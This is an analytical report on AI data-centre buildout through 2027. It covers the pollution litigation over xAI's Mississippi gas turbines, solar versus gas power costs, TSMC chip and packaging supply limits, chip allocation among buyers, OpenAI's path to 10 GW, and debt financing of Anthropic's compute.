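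Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* adds that the same turbines could emit 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Actual emissions may have been lower. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, and that turbines were still running nearly two weeks after the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that such machines need permits first.

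The later Tom's Hardware headline *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. The plant's growth from 27 turbines to 69, about two and a half times as many, probably explains most of the difference.

Residents have also brought a class action over noise. Gaffney describes a constant drone like a plane taking off, which a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce.

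xAI answered that it had relied on the state's advice. It also argued that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources and that the Constitution does not allow citizen groups to bring such suits. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown rejected the constitutional argument and ruled that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but said that this did not bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue and does not order the company to turn anything off.

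The federal government has tried to stop the case. In a June filing quoted by the Mississippi Free Press, the Justice Department argued that the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because the turbines power AI that the military uses. On 19 October the court rejected the department's attempt to end the case. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

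Fines alone would probably not have made waiting worthwhile for SpaceX. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $8.6 million a day, or $260 million a month. A gigawatt of computing earns several times that. SpaceX also faces up to $6.1 million in state penalties for starting work on data centre facilities in Southaven without water permits, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). A gigawatt of computing earns that much in about three to six hours. The NAACP has asked for a court order to stop the turbines, which would cost SpaceX far more than the fines.

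### The permanent plant

SpaceX is building a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines in Southaven. Mississippi's permit board approved it unanimously in March 2026, after hundreds of people attended a February hearing to oppose it. xAI said the permit would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation", in a statement published by the Mississippi Free Press. The NAACP and two other groups appealed in April. The board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

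The new turbines should be cleaner than the temporary ones. According to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, xAI's application says they could emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, or about 1.1 tons per megawatt. The NAACP's figures for the first 27 temporary turbines work out to more than three times as much per megawatt in nitrogen oxides alone. The new plant could still emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The NAACP cites an independent study that estimates the plant's fine particles would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year.

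The company told the Memphis Flyer that all 69 temporary turbines are due to be removed by July 2027. Its agreement with the state lets 13 of them run past their original 12-month limit. Environmental groups object that this allows another year of illegal pollution.

The permanent plant alone will be too small to run Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated in late November that the campus has about 1.74 GW of facility power, so a 1.2 GW plant would leave it more than 500 MW short even with every turbine working. SpaceX therefore needs the new grid connection of almost 1 GW that Elon Musk described on 29 November, or some other supply, before it removes the last temporary turbines. If the connection is late, the company will have to ask for more time or turn off some of its chips.

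### Abilene's smaller gas plant

OpenAI's Abilene campus relies much less on its own generation. It has a large grid substation, and Crusoe's 2025 permit filings described about 360 MW of on-site gas turbines, less than a third of the finished campus's facility power. The turbines supplement the grid supply and serve as backup.

This arrangement makes Abilene less vulnerable to a court ruling or a turbine shortage, but its developer had to find a site where the grid could supply most of the power. Fitting out the buildings seems to have delayed the campus more than the power supply did, so a larger gas plant would probably not have sped it up much.

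### Would solar be faster and cheaper?

Newkirk and colleagues add the value of lost computing to the ordinary cost of electricity:

Speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operating costs + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

Lost computing = idle chip-hours before opening × rent per chip-hour

They discount future costs and electricity by 7% a year. They assume that solar with batteries takes two years to build and that a grid connection takes 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. Gas takes about four years, because the turbine arrives after 36 months and 30% of the 40-month construction job, or 12 months of work, has to wait for it.

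Time matters so much in this formula because chips earn far more than their electricity costs. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about one kilowatt, so each hour of delay saves perhaps 5 to 30 cents of electricity and loses $2.40 of computing. For the 100,000-chip site, opening two years earlier than a gas-powered site would provide $4.2 billion of additional computing. If the solar electricity costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the site would spend only about $90 million more a year.

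Solar with batteries has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of US locations, and the grid is cheapest almost everywhere else. If gas takes three years to come online instead of four, solar's share falls to about 55%, while gas is cheapest in 35% of locations and the grid in 9%. The grid remains the best choice in places such as East Texas, where industrial electricity costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes three years.

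These results are for a design that runs direct current (DC) from the panels and batteries to the chips. Avoiding conversion to alternating current lowers the cost by 18% on average, and in West Texas from $0.33 to $0.27 per kilowatt-hour. But some of the safety equipment this design needs is not yet on the market, and Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown how the design performs above 100 MW.

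The model's grid waiting times are also uncertain. They are medians for power plants that began operating between 2018 and 2023, which Newkirk and colleagues consider the best available substitute for data on large customers. Actual waits for data centres could be longer or shorter. The previous section gives a seven-year wait for a data centre in Virginia, longer than any in the model, but a flexible customer might connect much sooner than a power plant. The model also leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

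Whether solar beats the grid depends heavily on the value of computing. In the median location, solar wins only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, or about $0.9 billion a month for a gigawatt. Cleanview's revenue estimate of $0.8 billion to $1 billion spans that threshold. At that value, solar and the grid would be about equally attractive in a typical location, and solar's 85% share would be much smaller.

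Size is a bigger problem when applying the result to a gigawatt campus. The modelled site needs 131 MW, and a gigawatt site would need nearly eight times as many panels and batteries. The model assumes that buying land causes no delay, which is much less plausible for the 16,700 acres a gigawatt site would need than for the modelled site, which is about an eighth of that size. Gas power also gets cheaper per kilowatt-hour as plants get larger, while the cost of solar hardly changes. In eastern Colorado the two cost the same at about 30 MW, and above that size gas is cheaper before counting the value of time.

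Developers' choices suggest that the companies in the greatest hurry can get gas power in less than the four years the model assumes. Meta is running Prometheus largely on gas plants, and Entergy is building three more for Hyperion. The model uses the same estimate for small turbines as for large ones, but Ghosh and colleagues give 18 to 24 months for delivery of small turbines, and SpaceX had 69 portable ones within about a year. If gas is as fast as solar, the better choice is whichever provides cheaper electricity, which at a gigawatt would usually be gas.

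Portable turbines are in limited supply, however. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued construction to use up the rental fleet and the grid's spare capacity, after which developers would have to join the queue for new turbines. Solar would then be faster, at least where land is easy to buy. But a solar project that starts in December 2026 and takes two years would not supply power until the end of 2028, so it can't help a company meet a 2027 target.

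## How many gigawatts of AI chips can be made, and who gets them

In 2026, customers want far more AI chips than factories can make. The AI chips sold in 2025 need about 12 GW of IT power, and those sold in 2026 will probably need about 20 GW. A company that bought a tenth of the 2026 output would gain 2 GW. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and no company has had a share as high as 40%.

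### What an AI chip is made of

An AI chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell is several pieces of silicon in one package. The processors do the arithmetic. A factory, or fab, prints them on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across and cuts them out. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processors and feed them data much faster than ordinary memory can. Advanced packaging mounts the processors and the memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. The chip can't be finished if the processors, the memory or the packaging is missing.

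A gigawatt of GB200 systems has about 478,000 Blackwell chips, each with two large processors and eight memory stacks. That requires about 3.8 million memory stacks and 478,000 packages. A wafer has room for about 60 of these processors, so if four-fifths of them work, the gigawatt also needs about 20,000 wafers. The servers' ordinary processors and network switches need additional wafers.

### Wafers

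Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes processors for AI companies, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that almost all of them work with TSMC (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but Wei estimates that a customer needs about five years to adopt a new manufacturer's technology, test designs on it and build up production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

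TSMC names its production processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. Blackwell uses a version of the 5-nanometre process, while Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, and Amazon's Trainium3 use 3-nanometre processes. The same production lines also make phone chips and ordinary computer processors, and demand for those processors is growing. Wei told investors in July that TSMC works with customers to divide wafers among the different kinds of chip.

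TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025, but a new fab takes two to three years to build. In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He expected a significant increase in 2028 and 2029.

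Some fabs that TSMC began earlier will open sooner. The table shows the dates given for 3-nanometre fabs on the October earnings call, which 张 transcribes in *台积电法说会*.

| 3-nanometre fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second fab) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second fab) | 2028 |

These dates are for the start of production, and a fab needs time to reach full output. Each wafer also spends about three months in the fab, and packaging, server assembly and the deployment lag add several more. The Arizona fab is therefore unlikely to have much effect on how many AI chips are running at the end of 2027.

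Until then, most of the growth has to come from existing sites. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and trying to get more wafers from each fab. It also expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, mainly for phones and data centre chips. At a company event earlier in 2026, it showed 3- and 5-nanometre capacity growing by about 25% a year between 2022 and 2027. When an analyst asked in July whether that rate still applied, Wei said it was now higher but gave no figure.

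### Packaging

TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, mostly with a method it calls CoWoS. In July Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing method from Intel, EMIB-T, because TSMC could sell more wafers if someone else packaged the chips. Equipment for testing finished chips was also in short supply.

TSMC doesn't publish how many packages it makes, but its revenue gives an idea of the growth. Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and in January the company expected a share in the low teens for 2026. Given TSMC's total revenue, those shares imply that packaging revenue grew about 70% in 2025 and would grow 70 to 85% in 2026. Higher prices account for some of this growth.

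Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now makes packages with five times the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. A larger package holds more processors and memory but takes up more of the packaging line. The number of packages can therefore grow more slowly than the computing capacity they contain.

### Memory

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all high-bandwidth memory. New memory factories take years to build too, but the makers can switch production lines from ordinary memory, which leaves less of it for phones and computers. In January Wei expected almost no growth in the number of phones and PCs sold in 2026 because of higher memory prices. By July he was describing rising component prices as a problem for consumer electronics in general.

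Memory makers' profits are another sign that memory is scarce. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which means it sells its products for about seven times what they cost to make. TSMC's own margin was about 68%, so its prices were roughly three times its costs. The memory company's margin covers all kinds of memory, so it doesn't show how much HBM the makers can supply or how much AI companies are still waiting for.

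### Which part is scarcest

Wafers will probably be the scarcest part over the next two years, although packaging was at least as tight in mid-2026 and memory may be too. In July, when an analyst asked whether demand for TSMC's newest processes exceeded supply by 30 to 50% or more, Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". In October he said that it was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders. On 23 November, TSMC executive Cliff Hou spoke at a government meeting called to steady confidence after recent doubts about AI, and DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported that advanced capacity was still short of demand.

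TSMC's revenue forecasts support its claim that its products are scarce, though it has an interest in making that claim, especially when investors are nervous. It forecast revenue growth for 2026 of close to 30% in January, slightly above 40% in July and 44% in October. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that suppliers thought the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

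Packaging and memory also have more ways to expand. Intel and specialist packaging firms can take some of TSMC's packaging work, and memory makers can move lines away from ordinary memory, but no other company can quickly replace TSMC's most advanced wafers. A shortage of small parts can still delay servers. Wei said in July that the chips that regulate power in AI data centres were in short supply, even though they are made with old, simple processes.

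### From chips sold to gigawatts

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million were operational if chips take one quarter to install after their sale, or 12 million if they take two. The total tripled during 2025, so about 13.3 million were sold that year.

The power those chips need depends on how efficient they are. If all of them had been GB200s, at 2.53 H100e and 2,090 watts each:

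13.3 million ÷ 2.53 = 5.3 million chips

5.3 million × 2,090 W = 11 GW

The real total was higher, because sales also included older Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium2, which do less computing per watt. The year's sales would need 13 GW at the average efficiency of AI chips in use at the end of 2025, which was about a million H100e per gigawatt. New chips are generally more efficient than that average, so the real total is probably between the two estimates, at about 12 GW of IT power.

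Epoch AI suggested in May that the world's AI computing capacity would roughly triple again in 2026, but its rule of thumb implies a lower figure. Hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2 times as much new capacity as in 2025, or 29 million H100e, which would multiply total capacity by about 2.5. At the GB200's efficiency, the new chips would need 24 GW.

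An estimate based on TSMC's revenue is slightly lower. TSMC's sales of high-performance computing chips, which include AI chips, ordinary processors and network chips, were about $71 billion in 2025. They should reach about $117 billion in 2026 if they remain the same share of TSMC's revenue as in the last quarter. That 65% growth would raise AI chip output from 12 GW to about 20 GW. If TSMC's prices rose 20%, as one analyst estimated they had in each of the previous two years, the number of wafers would grow less than revenue, and output would be nearer 17 GW.

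About 20 GW of IT power is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2026, with a range of 17 to 24 GW. Tripling the world's computing capacity would require 40 million H100e of new chips, or 33 GW at the GB200's efficiency. That is unlikely given TSMC's growth, unless much more efficient chips make up a large part of the year's sales.

Two growth rates from TSMC give a rough range of 25 to 31 GW for output in 2027. The lower end is based on 25% growth, the planned rate for 3- and 5-nanometre capacity. The upper end is based on 55% growth, in line with the company's January forecast for AI chip revenue between 2024 and 2029. AI output can grow faster than total capacity because TSMC can shift some wafers from phone chips to AI chips. Wei said in July that AI revenue would grow faster than the January forecast, but some of that growth will come from higher prices.

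### What one company could add in a year

The table applies three shares to each year's output, in gigawatts of IT power.

| Share of world output | 2025 (12 GW) | 2026 (20 GW) | 2027 (25–31 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5–3.1 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.0–6.2 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 8.0 | 10.0–12.4 |

These figures are for chips purchased. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, those that start in a calendar year were sold from the previous October through September. While sales grow by about two-thirds a year, the capacity that starts running in a year is about 12% smaller than that year's purchases. A company that bought 4 GW in 2026 would add about 3.5 GW of running capacity that year.

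A large AI developer can realistically get 10% of the AI chips made in a year. OpenAI added 1.3 GW of rented chips in 2025, about 11% of that year's output. A 20% share is harder to reach. Even Microsoft, when it was Nvidia's largest customer, bought only about 14% of the world's AI chips.

No company on record has come close to the share in the 40% row. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google together bought about half of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so those purchases were roughly a third of all AI chips. A company with 40% of output would have a larger share than those four combined bought from Nvidia.

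### How the supply is shared out

Large buyers order Nvidia's chips long before they can use them. Epoch AI cites an August 2024 report that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, worth about $15 billion. Those chips would need about 0.84 GW. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had reportedly each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, though buyers later cancelled or postponed some orders when the racks overheated.

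The next table shows roughly how Nvidia's 2025 output was divided, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The gigawatt figures are based on the assumption that Nvidia's chips made up 65% of the 12 GW sold that year, the same as their share of the total stock.

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 1.6 GW |
| Meta | 13% | 1.0 GW |
| Amazon | 9% | 0.7 GW |
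| Google | 9% | 0.7 GW |
| Oracle | 7–8% | 0.6 GW |
| Everyone else | About 40% | 3.2 GW |

The five largest buyers accounted for just over half of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Their share was smaller than earlier in 2025, and Nvidia said its other customers were growing faster, so the largest buyers were not crowding out the rest. Hyperscalers probably got a slightly larger share of the chips than of the revenue, because they pay lower prices.

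Nvidia can sell only as many chips as its suppliers' capacity allows, so allocation begins at TSMC. Customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years before they need the chips. Cloud companies have also begun asking TSMC directly for capacity, even though Nvidia or another designer places the order. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, does not take their requests at face value. He said in July that each customer may honestly believe its own forecast, but that the forecasts can't all come true at once.

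A company has limited ability to get more chips by offering a higher price. TSMC's revenue from AI chips was about $22 billion in 2025, or $1.8 billion per gigawatt, while the servers and networks for a gigawatt cost about $26 billion. Doubling TSMC's price would add only about 7% to the buyer's bill, and many AI companies would gladly pay that for earlier delivery. But Wei says that TSMC will not suddenly multiply its prices, because it wants its customers to survive and to trust it. When prices don't rise enough to match demand with supply, the manufacturer has to choose among its customers, which favours companies with long relationships and large earlier orders over a newcomer with money.

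### Why designing a chip doesn't avoid the queue

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium let the two companies get AI chips without depending on Nvidia's allocation or paying its profit margin. Both chips still need wafers from TSMC, advanced packaging, and memory from the same three makers that supply Nvidia. One industry analyst cited by Epoch AI claimed that a shortage of TPUs had forced Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities.

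A company without a chip of its own can't get one quickly. Wei estimates that learning to use an advanced process and designing a product for it takes two to three years, and that reaching high volume takes another one to two. A project that began in December 2026 would reach high volume sometime between late 2029 and late 2031.

It is quicker to buy someone else's design, as Anthropic is doing with the TPU. Broadcom expects Anthropic to want 5 GW in 2027. If that is all new IT power, Anthropic's purchases from Broadcom alone would take 16 to 20% of that year's world output. Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, expects Broadcom's chips to make up more than 70% of the company's computing by the end of the decade.

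Tesla and SpaceX have started a project called Terafab to make their own chips. TSMC is discussing a partnership, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. Even with TSMC's help, a new fab would take two to three years to build.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also grow by taking a larger share of the chips that would have gone to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing capacity every year while the world's total tripled, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% in five. After that, neither could grow much faster than the world's total. They would reach this limit sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX were expanding at the same rate.

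### Chips or powered buildings?

Executives at Microsoft and TSMC have given opposite answers on whether chips or power are scarcer. In late 2025 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that the company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. In January 2026 an analyst asked TSMC's C.C. Wei whether power would limit AI, and he answered "Not yet". Wei said that all the large cloud companies had told him they began planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were now the bottleneck.

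Wei's view changed during the year. In June he said that TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). On the same occasion he named electricity and chip capacity as the main constraints on AI (DIGITIMES, *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能*, 2026). By October TSMC had sent its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, and Wei said that the cloud companies were well prepared.

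Cloud companies' statements to TSMC that they are ready to use its chips are weaker evidence than they seem, because a customer that admitted it was short of power could lose some of its allocation. TSMC also checks their buildings and racks, because it does not want its chips to end up in storage. These site visits are more convincing, but TSMC has not published which sites its teams saw or what they measured.

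Orders and profit margins are better evidence that chips were the tighter limit in 2026. Buyers kept raising their orders, although they have little reason to stockpile chips for long, and TSMC and the memory makers earned very high margins. Large orders can continue for a while after data centre construction falls behind, because customers commit far ahead, but a general surplus of uninstalled chips should have begun to show by the end of the year.

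Two other facts that people cite in this debate don't settle it. The rent for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, but a shortage of running chips would raise rents whether it came from a lack of silicon or of electricity. The 4 to 8 million H100e that had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025 could all have been in normal transit and installation.

Powered buildings were not plentiful either. Chips with 20 GW of IT power need 24 to 28 GW of facility power, but SynMax expected only about 10 GW of data centres to open during the year. Sites that SynMax does not cover, older buildings converted to AI, and chips that replace old ones can make up part of the difference. Even so, a large surplus of powered buildings was unlikely, so chips and buildings were probably both close to the limit.

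Chips and buildings can both be in short supply at once because they belong to particular companies. In this example, the two companies together have exactly enough room for their chips.

| | Chips bought | Powered buildings | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3 GW | 2 GW | 2 GW |
| Company B | 2 GW | 3 GW | 2 GW |
| Total | 5 GW | 5 GW | 4 GW |

Company A, with chips in storage, would call power the bottleneck, while Company B, with an empty hall, would call it chips. If B rented its spare gigawatt of space to A, all 5 GW would run. Cloud companies often make such deals, but the chips have to suit the building's cooling and power equipment, and a company may not want to help a competitor.

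A company can face different limits at different sites. Meta finished tents at Prometheus before the gas plants for them were ready, so more chips would not have helped it there. Google decided to rent chips from SpaceX, which suggests that even the largest owner of AI chips could not get enough of its own capacity running in time.

By around 2028, a company that struggled to get chips in 2026 could have enough of them but too little power to run them. TSMC's large increase in output is due around then, when grid power may also be getting harder to find.

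## Whether one company can reach ten gigawatts by the end of 2027

OpenAI will probably have 8 or 9 GW of AI capacity running at the end of 2027, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of reaching 10 GW. Its internal forecast, as Epoch AI reported in May 2026, is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity has to grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which is slower than its threefold growth in each of the two previous years. But OpenAI would have to add about 10 GW in two years, far more than it added in the previous two. For comparison, all 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had a total of 15.7 GW of IT power.

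Some of that growth has already happened. OpenAI's spending suggests that it will end 2026 with 4.5 to 6 GW, so it needs another 4 to 5.5 GW in 2027 to reach 10 GW. Five things then have to be true:

1. Enough data centres are far enough along to hold the chips.
2. The sites can get the electricity, which is 12 to 14 GW of facility power for the whole fleet.
3. OpenAI's suppliers can give it roughly 14 to 23% of the AI chips that start running worldwide in 2027.
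4. Somebody pays for the new capacity, at a cost of about $150 billion to $210 billion for 2027 alone.
5. The chips, buildings and power arrive together and nearly on time.

### Sites and power

Most of the large campuses planned for OpenAI will open after 2027. The Ohio campus it leased in August has no capacity due before 2028. Project Camellia, in Georgia, has 3.2 GW of electricity on order for delivery between 2028 and 2032, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Epoch AI projects that the American Stargate sites will exceed 9 GW, but only by 2029. Other developers have proposed far more capacity than OpenAI could use, and large American customers have now requested grid connections for more than 1,000 GW. SemiAnalysis considers most of these projects speculative and expects such sites to appear in 2028 or later.

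OpenAI can still grow without its own campuses, because it rents from most of the large cloud companies. In October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates this at about 7 GW. The paper also counts more than 10 GW of contracts that Microsoft signed in the first seven months of 2026, but this capacity will arrive in late 2027 and 2028.

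The five campuses in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast gained an average of 0.66 GW each in 13 months. OpenAI therefore needs to add as much capacity in one year as six to eight such campuses would. No single developer has added that much in a year, but Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google could together if they put OpenAI ahead of other customers and their own products. Small suppliers help only a little. Dina reports that OpenAI is renting 457 MW from TensorWave, about a tenth of what it needs for the year.

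A fleet with 10 GW of IT power would have a higher peak demand than New York City. PJM's shortage of power plants would be a serious obstacle if all this demand were in one region, but OpenAI's suppliers can spread it over many grids and use gas turbines where grid connections are slow. They can also offer to use less power when demand on the grid is high. For example, Project Camellia's agreement lets the utility cut the project's supply by up to 1,000 MW, nearly a third of the total. A lack of power will probably delay individual sites in 2027 without limiting the whole fleet.

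### Chips

AI chips needing roughly 24 to 28 GW of IT power will start running worldwide in 2027, assuming installation takes one quarter. OpenAI got about 11% of the chips sold in 2025. If it ends 2026 with 4.5 to 6 GW, its share for 2026 will have been 15 to 23%. It would then need roughly the same share of a larger total to reach 10 GW in 2027, or 21 to 31% to reach 12 GW.

Other buyers want the same chips, and several of them own the data centres that OpenAI rents. Microsoft also has a reason to keep chips because it can sell access to OpenAI's models. However, OpenAI has announced agreements for 6 GW of AMD chips, at least 10 GW of Nvidia chips and about 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Together these exceed what it needs, but they run over several years and don't show how many chips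 TSMC can make in time.

### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates range from $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, and much of the difference comes from the kind of gigawatt.

| Source | Cost per GW | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $38 billion | IT power |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About $30 billion | Facility power |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | $44 billion | Server power |
| Nvidia's chief executive | Up to $50 billion | Not specified |

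The $44 billion estimate is almost the same as the $38 billion one when both are expressed per gigawatt of IT power. Including shared equipment such as switches, a gigawatt of server power corresponds to 1.14 GW of IT power, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion.

Jensen Huang's figure is harder to explain. The Information quotes him as saying that a gigawatt can cost "as much as" $50 billion, so it may describe an expensive site rather than a typical one. Newer chips may also cost more per watt, while Epoch AI uses the same cost for every chip generation. Another possible reason is that Epoch AI's figure includes substations but not power plants. The Ohio campus will need a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to Deutscher. Spread over 8 GW of IT power, that adds nearly $5 billion per gigawatt.

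Anthropic's borrowing is an independent check on Epoch AI's cost model. Investors have lent $34.5 billion for its TPU systems and $15.2 billion to build five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. If the TPUs fill those sites, the loans come to about $35 billion per gigawatt. The true cost is probably somewhat higher, because developers normally put in some of their own money.

At $38 billion per gigawatt, growing from 1.9 GW to 10 GW costs about $310 billion, and growing to 12 GW costs about $380 billion. At Huang's price the second figure is $505 billion. OpenAI pays this over time, because its rent has to cover its suppliers' costs. Epoch AI converts the initial cost into a yearly one with a capital recovery factor, the yearly payment that repays each dollar with a return over the life of the equipment. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Applied to the $38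 billion, with electricity added, in billions of dollars a year:

(26 × 0.24) + (12 × 0.13) + 0.6 = 8.4

Epoch AI's own total, which includes maintenance, staff and taxes, is $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. This total depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. A gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

### Who can pay for it

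The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of the cash that their businesses bring in. For Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together, that cash has been growing by 23% a year and capital spending by 70%, according to Epoch AI. On those trends, spending overtook cash around the third quarter of 2026. The date varies a great deal by company:

| Company | Capital spending passes operating cash flow |
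|---|---|
| Oracle | Already passed by mid-2026 |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 |

All five are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years. But the companies increasingly have to fund any further growth in spending from savings, loans or new shares. FactSet (2026) put their combined capital spending for the 2026 financial year at more than $690 billion. Fortune (2026), citing figures from the rating agency S&P Global, reports that hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia had issued $225 billion of bonds in 2026 by July. Lenders had begun to ask for higher interest, and S&P described them as "growing leery".

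OpenAI is a riskier borrower than any of the five. Renting a gigawatt costs about $10 billion to $14 billion a year, so renting 10 GW would cost $100 billion to $140 billion, two to three times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. In February its annualised revenue was a little over $25 billion. By April it had missed its targets for revenue and new users. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Quartz (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told colleagues that the company might be unable to honour future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the suggestion of a split between them "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". Several bonds linked to data centres still fell sharply that day, Bisnow reports.

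Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its total planned compute spending by more than 40% between February and July, while its projected cash losses fell to $278 billion. Both the spending plan and the loss projection depend on revenue that OpenAI has yet to earn.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that revenue will easily cover the rent. They calculate that OpenAI or Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion a year by using a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips to sell answers to businesses, against about $12 billion in rent. Actual revenue is much lower. Anthropic was earning $47 billion a year in May 2026 from about 2 GW, or about $23 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI was earning at most $13 billion per gigawatt in February. Both companies use much of their capacity for research or training, and OpenAI also serves people who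 pay nothing. The $100 billion figure assumes that every chip is used to sell answers at full price and that customers want that many answers.

### Borrowing against a supplier's promise

A young company can borrow far more if a richer one guarantees the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing. Investors have since committed to lend almost exactly that amount.

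Investors finance the chips by lending to a company created only to buy the TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers most of any remaining loss. The table lists the three groups of lenders in the order they are repaid.

| Loan | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
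|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B loan shows that some investors will lend to Anthropic without a guarantee, for 2.75 percentage points more than A2. Paying the same 8.5% on the other $30 billion would add roughly $0.8 billion a year in interest, which Anthropic could afford. The guarantee probably affects how many investors are willing to lend more than it affects the interest rate.

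The five data centres have a similar arrangement. A cloud company called Fluidstack rents the buildings and provides them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's guarantee, the loans for one site, Lake Mariner in New York, carry 7.75% interest. Construction could still run late, and the guarantee starts only when the lease does.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the frontier labs. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way by the end of 2028. The plan does not yet have a pool of money behind it, and it would need around $700 billion at the cost per gigawatt of Anthropic's deal. The guarantees are least reliable when lenders would need them, because a slump in demand for AI that stopped Anthropic from paying its rent would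 also hurt Broadcom's sales and the resale value of the racks.

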